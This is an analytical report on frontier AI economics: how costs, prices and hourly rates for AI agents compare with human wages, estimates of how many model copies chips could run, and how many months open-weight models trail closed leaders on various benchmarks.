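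The frontier cost fell three of the five times a new model took the lead. From June to the end of October, it dropped by about 30%. Adding Fable 5.2 turns that drop into a 2.4-fold rise over five months, equivalent to more than 8-fold over a year. That rate is well within the 3- to 18-fold range that Gundlach and colleagues found, but it depends entirely on one model. Their trends, with five to seven record-holders each, could be just as sensitive to a single model.

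The result also depends on the rule that only the top score counts. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1, so a buyer could get the best available score for less than half of Fable's cost. In November, a buyer who accepted a score three points below the record could use GPT-6.2 Astra, probably for less than a fifth of the price of Fable 5.2. The frontier cost is a good measure for users who need the highest score, but for most others it overstates how much more expensive very good AI has become.

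### The cost of testing the best models

The expense of running frontier models also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the models can do. At Anthropic's posted price, the output tokens that Fable 5.2 wrote for the index would cost $11,000, before any charge for input. A year earlier, running the whole index on Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1,498, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, though that older version of the index had easier tasks.

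Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant up to late 2025, but it reached thousands of dollars for some models. A company like Artificial Analysis can pay that, but a small university group comparing ten models may not be able to. Developers face a similar expense during training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks. If each attempt becomes longer and more expensive, developers can try fewer changes on the same budget, which could slow the next improvement.

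Gundlach and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark score also publish what it cost to achieve, so that readers can tell whether a new record came from a better model or from more spending.

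## What human-level work by AI costs, against a human wage

On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on average, or about $36 per hour of work, which is about what many professionals earn. Whether the model is cheaper than a person depends on how long the person would take to do the same task and how often the model's work is good enough to use.

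### What "human-level" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a model is human-level if it matches a professional on one task, such as translating a contract. A broader measure is the share of real paid jobs it can finish to a professional standard. In the broadest sense, a single system must be able to do everything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition close to the broadest one: an AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. He also notes that this definition leaves out most whole jobs, because people do more at work than use a computer.

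The cost of AI work can be compared with a human wage only when the system can finish the work. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord therefore suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system to do it better than people costs more or less than their wages.

### Hundreds of millions of copies, or a few expensive ones

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the first fully human-level system would be cheap to run in huge numbers. His forecast, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, concerns a single system, built around 2036, that can do anything a remote worker can. He adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The number of copies that the training chips can run at once is then

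N = C / (r × T)

where C is the number of operations used in training, r is the number each copy needs per second, and T is the length of the training run in seconds. If training takes a year, N is about 300 million. If it takes six months, the developer must have twice as many chips and can run twice as many copies.

Karnofsky compares several hundred million copies of an AI model to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and he treats that number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on each chip.

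His assumptions also imply a very low hourly cost. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, enough to run ten copies. At the rental price Erdil used, $2 an hour, each copy would cost 20 cents an hour if the chip ran at full capacity. At 17% of capacity, his estimate for chips writing answers, each would cost about $1.20 an hour, which almost any employer would pay for a competent remote worker.

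Ord thinks developers may reach human level by having the model do far more computing on each task instead of training a much larger model. Each copy would then cost more to run, and the same chips would support fewer copies. If every copy needs 100 times as much inference, the developer can run 1% as many. Ord expects there may even be a period when the system costs more than the people it matches.

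His rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its initial training by 10^0.7, or about five. Matching a tenfold larger training run therefore takes about 27 times as much inference, and a hundredfold larger run about 720 times as much. The table applies these multiples to Karnofsky's example, still at $2 an hour for an H100.

| Inference per copy, compared with Karnofsky's assumption | Copies on the training chips | Cost per copy per hour |
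|---|---|---|
| The same | 300 million | $1.20 |
| 27 times | 11 million | $32 |
| 100 times | 3 million | $120 |
| 720 times | 420,000 | $860 |

The chips of 2036 would lower the hourly costs but would not change the ratios between the rows. The last row may also be unrealistic. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the essay, Ord (2025) notes that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few tenfold increases. He adds that the extra computing could make the copies slower instead of fewer, which would reduce the work they do each day by the same amount.

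Karnofsky and Ord therefore disagree mainly about r, the computing each copy needs. Karnofsky assumes that a system costs far more to train than to run, and Ord expects that gap to shrink.

Ord also describes how developers can keep r low by spending the extra inference during training. They distill a model's long reasoning into a new model that reaches the same answers directly. Google DeepMind did this with its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which searched thousands of positions to choose a move. DeepMind trained the program's network to predict what the search would find, and the improved network then guided the next round of searches. If this method works, the developer pays for the long reasoning once, and the result looks more like Karnofsky's forecast.

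Estimates for actual models fall between the two. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words a second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Adjusted for speed, one developer's copies would match the activity of at least tens of millions of workers.

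The period Ord describes, when AI costs more than a human worker, could be short. The cost of matching o3's puzzle score fell roughly 3,000-fold in 14 months, though that was an extreme case. If prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year, a system that starts at 100 times a worker's wage would match that wage in about two to three years. Ord thinks such a delay would be useful, because researchers could study the system and political leaders could see it demonstrated before it changed the economy.

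### The price of an hour

Suppose an AI agent uses five million tokens an hour at a blended input and output price of $10 per million, so that it costs $50 an hour. If the price of the same performance falls 13-fold in a year, the hourly cost drops to about $4. If it falls fivefold, the cost is $10. An employer who cannot switch models would still pay more than $46 an hour if the price fell by only 7%, the annual decline Zhu found for existing models.

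The blended price varies a great deal with the mix of tokens. At its posted prices, Fable 5.2 averages $10 if one token in sixteen is output and no input comes from the cache. With the mostly cached mix that Smékal recorded for Kimi K3, Fable would average about $1.56, and the same hour would cost about $8.

An hourly rate can also mislead when agents work at different speeds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can have Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times faster for double the price. The agent in the example would then cost $250 an hour, five times as much, but each job would cost only twice as much because it would take 40% of the time. It is fairer to compare the agent's bill for a finished job with what a person would charge for it.

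### Failed attempts and human checking

Suppose a professional charges $60 for a job. An AI agent's attempt costs $50 in inference plus $15 for a person's time to check the result, and half of the attempts succeed. *Cost-of-Pass* divides the full cost of an attempt by the success rate, which here gives $65 / 0.5 = $130 per success, more than twice the professional's price. If inference falls to $4 a year later, the cost per success falls to $19 / 0.5 = $38, well below the professional's price, and checking makes up most of it.

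The division is only correct if every attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Often a model does some jobs well nearly every time and fails at others however often it tries. An employer who keeps retrying the second kind pays for more inference and checking without getting the job done.

The next table shows what 100 of these jobs cost at the later price of $4. In the middle column, every attempt has a 50% chance of success. In the last column, the agent always succeeds at 50 of the jobs and always fails at the other 50. The professional does any jobs the agent doesn't finish.

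| Policy | Failures are random | Failures cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Professional does all the jobs | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| One attempt by the agent, then the professional | $4,900 | $4,900 |
| Up to three attempts, then the professional | $4,075 | $6,800 |

Retrying saves money if failures are random, but if they cluster in certain jobs, retrying makes the agent more expensive than not using AI at all. An employer who could tell in advance which 50 jobs the agent can do would pay only $3,950, less than under any policy in the table. Experience with a model's weak points can therefore save more than a further price cut.

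### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's (Mazeika et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

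These percentages do not show how much retrying would help. If Fable 5.2 had a 41.3% chance of success on each attempt at any project, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 93% of projects. That figure would be little more than 41% if the model can do some kinds of project and not others.

Cost per success is a poor way to choose between models. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 cost about 2.6 times as much per task as Opus 5.5. If the ratio were the same for freelance projects, Fable would cost about a third more per success than Opus, but a client whose project only Fable can do would still need Fable.

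Epoch AI ran a stricter test, giving models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools themselves. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the available marks.

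*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered those two newer models and four others, none of which met the standard for an employee.

A model could score 65% on every task without finishing any of them, because every draft could need repair. The cost of using the model then depends on how long a colleague needs to find and fix the faults, which can range from a few minutes to longer than doing the work from scratch. Dividing the inference bill by 0.65 would leave out the cost of that time.

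The Epoch AI test is small and comes from one research organisation with unusual work. The freelance projects are more varied, but a freelancer usually starts with a written brief, while an employee is expected to know what colleagues want. That difference may explain part of the gap between the two results.

AI can already cost far less than human engineers on large software projects. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

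GitHub's total cost is not public, but a rough calculation shows how large the saving could be. If a developer costs $250,000 a year, a team of five using the older method would cost $1.25 million to $2.5 million over one to two years. If five people had worked full time on the AI-assisted version for three and a half months, their pay and the AI bill would have come to about $485,000, with pay making up about three quarters of that. The total is 19–39% of the cost of the older method.

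The weakest part of this comparison is the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, since nobody did it that way. GitHub also sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to publicise a success. A rewrite is well suited to AI because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, which makes the result easier to check than most of the work Epoch AI tested.

These savings will probably come mostly from expensive work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, and they expect the divide between tasks that do and tasks that don't to grow. They built their benchmark of 206 tasks around fields where they think the best models matter most, including chip design, finance and law.

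### How many agents the chips could run

Even if an agent is cheaper than a worker, companies can use agents widely only if there are enough chips to run them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support. They defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate the supply of Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

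Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips it covers could run 33 million to 171 million agents on frontier models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as about 4.2 full-time employees, so together they would match the hours of roughly 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

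That difference supports Ord's argument that the number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, all on one developer's chips, would also be more than the number of frontier-model copies that three years of worldwide chip shipments could run, though he was describing a much larger training run and a later decade.

The worker equivalents measure hours of work, which doesn't show how much gets finished. They are also based on every chip running agents all the time, but developers need many chips for training and research. If only 20% of the computing power were used to serve customers, frontier agents would work as many hours as 28 million to 144 million people. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell suggests that, at least in research, millions of AIs may also be held back by how well anyone can divide a problem among them and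 combine the results.

Li and Bye calculate that selling 20% of the computing at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. That range appears to correspond to the 30 million to 60 million agents that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives for Claude Fable 5. If so, the revenue is about $50 per agent-hour, as in the example above.

A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that using current prices is a big assumption when prices fall by about half each quarter. If prices fell 13-fold, the same sales would be worth between $200 billion and $400 billion. If leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to use all the chips.

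There is demand for delegating work to AI. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to measure how quickly this supply is growing. The index compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

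More efficient models add to this growth. If a new model does the same job with half the computing, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity supports 9.2 times as many jobs. If companies instead move to a frontier model that needs five times as much computing per job, the same increase supports slightly fewer jobs than before.

Capacity could also grow more slowly than demand. If revenue rises fivefold and the capacity behind it 4.6-fold, revenue per unit of capacity rises about 9%. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise the price of frontier access for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller models. Employers would have an advantage over users such as students in bidding for scarce capacity, because employers can offset the price with savings on wages. A law firm, for example, can profitably pay $50 for an hour of an agent's work that saves $100 of a lawyer's time.

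## How many months followers trail the leaders

A user who cannot afford the best model, or cannot get permission to use it, has to wait for another developer to match it. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and measure the lag between different start and end dates.

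### Lag in months and gap in points

The capability lag of a follower's model is

lag = D − T(S)

where S is the model's score on a test, D is the date it came out, and T(S) is the first date on which a leader had a public model that scored at least S.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, using a scale from Artificial Analysis that covers models from different years. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, a lag of 64 days.

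Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Kimi's lag at release was still 64 days, but Kimi now trailed the best closed model by 31 points. The closed leaders had taken twelve weeks to rise from 323 to 337, but only ten more to reach 368. A follower can therefore have a short lag but a large gap in current scores, because the lag depends only on when the leader passed the follower's score, not on how far the leader has moved since.

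The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The lag was 52 days for Moonshot's customers and 64 days for a company that wanted to run the model itself. On December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and its score was 93 days behind the closed leaders.

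### Estimates for open-weight models

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the two tests.

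In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months and about 7 points, similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months and 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag using scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each of the 23 open-weight models that beat all earlier ones, it finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The latest of the 23, as of June 2026, was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. It scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

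Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by the length of tasks they can finish. The testing organisation METR estimates this length as the time a human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla finds that the leading closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open models can, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Open models therefore trail by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months.

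The table lists these estimates alongside several others. The figures for private and public benchmarks are based on how long open models took to pass a given score after a closed model first passed it. The scores were usually 5 percentage points apart, and the data cover about 110 such delays across 17 benchmarks.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average | October 2025 | 3 months |
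| ECI, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 3 months |
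| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | About 6 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's figure is at the low end of that range. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks after Amodei's remark. But Kimi K3's strong general scores do not measure its hacking ability, and Epoch AI still found a lag of half a year in October.

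Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and in *Podcast #21* (2026) Lambert calls it the best the United States has had in a while. An organisation that refuses to use Chinese models would therefore be about six months behind the closed leaders instead of three.

### The same model on different tests

The measured lag of DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, depends heavily on the test. In yaroslavvb's series, it has the longest lag of any record-setting open model, at 9.8 months, because it only matched Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, V3 beat Claude 3 Opus by more than five points. The first closed model to score higher than V3 was OpenAI's o1-preview, released three and a half months before V3.

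*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gets a result between those two. It tested models on benchmarks that were popular when the models were new. V3 scored 94.1, and GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months older, scored 95.5. The Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used consists of hard tests chosen in 2026. Models from 2024 score low on it, so small score differences can change which closed model counts as the match.

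Open models also trailed by more on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, than on public ones (8–10 months compared with 4–6). This suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, but part of the difference could have other causes. People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to independent hosts that promise not to keep them, and some of those hosts run open models badly, which lowers those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

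Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem in October 2026, when it replaced much of its index. On the old version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. On the new one, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, Opus scored 58 again and Kimi scored 46. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

The new version generally spreads scores further apart, but this explains only part of the change. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 to 20 points, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it rose from 20 to 29. Doubling Kimi's old gap would give 6 points, half the gap Artificial Analysis measured. The rest must come from the private questions, the new subjects or both.

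Kimi trailed the leaders most on difficult academic questions (37% to Opus 5.5's 68%) and scientific research tasks (34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63%). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi scored 67%, the highest of any model, so by this test a company that needed only that skill faced no lag.

The best open model can change from one week to the next. When Artificial Analysis published the new index on October 27, Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32. Opus 5.5 scored 26 points higher, and even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36.

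### Small differences in score, large differences in time

Leaders' scores rise in steps, so a small error in a follower's score can change its lag by months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach that score, on November 18, 2025, which gives a lag of five months.

No closed model beat GPT-5's score of 150.0 until Gemini 3 Pro, three months later. If Kimi had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 instead, and its lag would have been 8.4 months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the other models' scores are treated as exact, the lower end would also give a lag of 8.4 months, and the upper end would have made Kimi the best model in the world for three days. An average over several releases is much more reliable than any one model's lag.

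Researchers also count different intervals. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was the first open model in Epoch AI's May table to score higher than o3, which had gone on sale 9.4 months earlier. But K2.5 beat o3 by about one point, and the first closed model to reach K2.5's score was GPT-5, so K2.5's lag by the definition above was 5.7 months.

The 9.4-month figure measures how long o3's level of performance was available only in closed models, and the 5.7-month figure measures how old the best open model's performance is. The count on private and public benchmarks includes both kinds of interval, so its lags are longer than those in studies based only on each new model's own score.

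These methods can't count a score until a follower reaches it. As of December 3, no open model had matched Fable 5.2, which had led open models for 24 days. That lead could end up lasting two months or a year.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match o1. In the current era, where models work as agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to beat Claude Opus 4.5.

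The halving of the lag depends on which closed model marks the start of the current era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it the most reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the researchers' own tests. Open models took six months to beat GPT-5.2, so starting with that model would make the fall from 8.5 months much smaller. With only three eras to compare, changing one starting model can undo the pattern.

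Like Cloutier and colleagues' figures, Mozilla's suggest that the gap is narrowing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla develops and promotes open-source software, and it argues for open AI in its report, though it also describes open AI's weaknesses.

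The average lag on the ECI rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. On the 17 private and public benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. By contrast, yaroslavvb finds that the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026.

These last two results conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A trend that starts with V3 begins at a lag of 9.8 months and falls steeply, while one that starts with R1, which Raschka puts at 130 days behind, has little room to fall. Raschka gives a lag at release for four other flagship open models: Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 (71 days), Kimi K3 in July 2026 (95 days), Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (64 days) and Amazon's Ergo in December 2026 (175 days). Those figures show no clear trend.

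Open models have probably stayed a few months behind the leaders on broad public tests since 2024, though the gap has varied widely from one release to the next. The claim that they are steadily catching up is weaker, because it depends on a starting point that favours it.

The gap in points is even less suitable for measuring a trend, because several of its changes came from new versions of the index. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5. The gap was 9 points in June, and in October it was 3 on the old index and 12 on the new one. It reached almost 20 when Fable 5.2 came out.

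### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

The best-known case of catching up began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. DeepSeek released R1 as a free download 130 days later, and it scored very well on mathematics and science tests. Investors took it as a sign that American companies had lost their advantage, and shares of companies that had gained from AI spending fell sharply before recovering.

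The 130 days run from the release of o1-preview to the release of R1. OpenAI had already released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and it scored 140.6 on the ECI, about 6 points above the preview's 134.6. That difference is almost as large as the average gap between open and closed models in Epoch AI's October 2025 study.

On Cloutier and colleagues' reasoning tests, where the best model of the era scores 100, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with an improved R1 on May 28, 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, which is the lag Cloutier and colleagues give in their comparison of eras. On the ECI, the improved R1 still scored one point below o1, at 139.6, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

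R1 did worse on unfamiliar work. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks described earlier. Neither R1 nor its improved version matched o1 there. By August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview, three other Chinese models (Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) had roughly caught up with DeepSeek, but no open model had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks.

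Catching up with o1 took 4.3 months, 8.5 months or more than 11 months, depending on the version of o1 and the test. The longest figure comes from the tasks that developers were least likely to have trained for. It may be the best guide to ordinary use, since Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think that changed in 2026 with models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

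However, some of the difference between test results and use remains. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

### How often the lead changes among closed laboratories

The same definition works for closed models. *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* charts how many months each OpenAI model was ahead of or behind Anthropic on the ECI. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, the overall lead passes back and forth between OpenAI and Google.

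| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | ECI score | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 103 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 | 70 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 156.6 | 14 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 | Still ahead in May |

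The lead changed hands four times in seven months. In three of the four changes, the new leader was ahead by about one point or less, which is too little to be sure that it was better.

Anthropic never led in this period, but its best models of 2026 were close behind. Claude Opus 4.6 had no lag in February 2026, because no earlier model had reached its score. In April, Opus 4.7 was released with a lag of 56 days and Meta's Muse Spark with a lag of 62. Both lags were about two months, compared with five for Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the table at the time.

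Claude Opus 4.5 shows the limits of the measure. It came out in November 2025 with almost the same score as GPT-5, which put it three and a half months behind. Yet Cloutier and colleagues report that most experts regard Opus 4.5 as the start of the agentic era. Programmers cared about how reliably it worked inside Anthropic's coding software, which the ECI did not capture.

### The leading laboratories in late 2026

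Google fell behind after February. It released no closed model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, until Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Argon scored 53 on the index Artificial Analysis used at the time, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The lead then changed twice in two weeks. On October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although only selected users could try it. Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on November 9 with 65.

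OpenAI and Google both released models within ten days of Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62, and Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released to the public on November 18, came third with 61. Only Fable 5.2 had reached either score before, so both models lagged by little more than a week, even though they scored 3 and 4 points below the leader.

Neon closed more of the gap in coding. On Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, Carbon was 3 points behind Opus 5.5 in October. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis rated Neon level with both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, at roughly half the cost.

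Other tests put the companies in a different order. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of high-value professional work, although they find it poor at software engineering. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google had the top three places in the week of November 16, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Fable 5.2 came seventh.

The differences on Arena are small. The site gives each model a rating like a chess player's, and a difference of Δ points means that the higher-rated model should win a share of

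1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of the votes. Carbon had 1527 points and Fable 5.2 had 1503, so Carbon should win about 53% of the time. Against Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model with 1488 points, it should win about 56%. For the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask, most people would barely notice the lag.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has slipped from near the top. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model was level with o3 on the ECI and within about 3 points of GPT-5, which came out a month later. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the new Artificial Analysis index and Google had the sixth. Grok 4.7 was still competitive at some tasks. On a test of office work, it was rated 1638 to Carbon's 1609, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was higher than both at 1678.

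Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no stable order on either the ECI or the Artificial Analysis index. The lead changes often, partly because releases have become much more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new leading model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. A customer who can switch between the three companies therefore seldom has to wait more than a couple of months for a second one to reach a given level.

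### Models that are not yet public

All these lags start when a leader's model becomes public, but its developer has usually had it for some time by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider Claude Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5. If it finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic had it for 114 days before Fable 5 went on sale.

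Followers also need time between finishing a model and releasing it, though probably less. The lag between the dates on which the two developers finished their models is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a model that matches a leader's 64 days after the leader's release. If the leader held its model back for 114 days before release and the follower held its own back for 30, the true lag is 148 days, more than twice the public figure. Lags measured from release dates therefore underestimate the true lag whenever leaders hold their models back longer than followers do.

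OpenAI's o3 gives a rough idea of how much a measured lag depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or from the date it went on sale. OpenAI announced o3's results on December 20, 2024 and put the model on sale 117 days later. Kimi K2.5 was the first open model to pass o3 on the ECI, 9.4 months after o3 went on sale and more than 13 months after the announcement. The longer figure is approximate because the version OpenAI sold was not identical to the one it announced.

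For someone worried about a dangerous capability, the important period may be the whole time that one company has it and nobody else can get it. In the example with a 64-day public lag, customers can buy access 114 days after the leader finishes training, but a freely downloadable version would arrive only after 178 days, or about six months.

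## Why followers catch up, and what could slow them

The leading laboratories spend far more on computing than the developers of open-weight models, yet their lead usually lasts only months. This is partly because training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. But cheaper training helps the leaders too, so it doesn't fully explain why the gap stays small.

### The access effect and the performance effect

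Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power ("compute") for training. The function f_h gives the number of arithmetic operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

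Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets developers get more performance from the same budget, so the biggest spenders reach new levels (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and training efficiency improves tenfold a year. A developer with $100 million can afford to train it after one year, and a developer with $1 million can after three. By then the capability has spread widely, but a developer spending $1 billion is still ahead because it can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

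Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on them now gains almost nothing. A leader may still keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. In trading or lawsuits, where the reward comes from beating an opponent, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

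This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Both assumptions favour followers, because leaders have raised their spending faster and keep many of their methods secret.

### Whether small budgets inherit the earth

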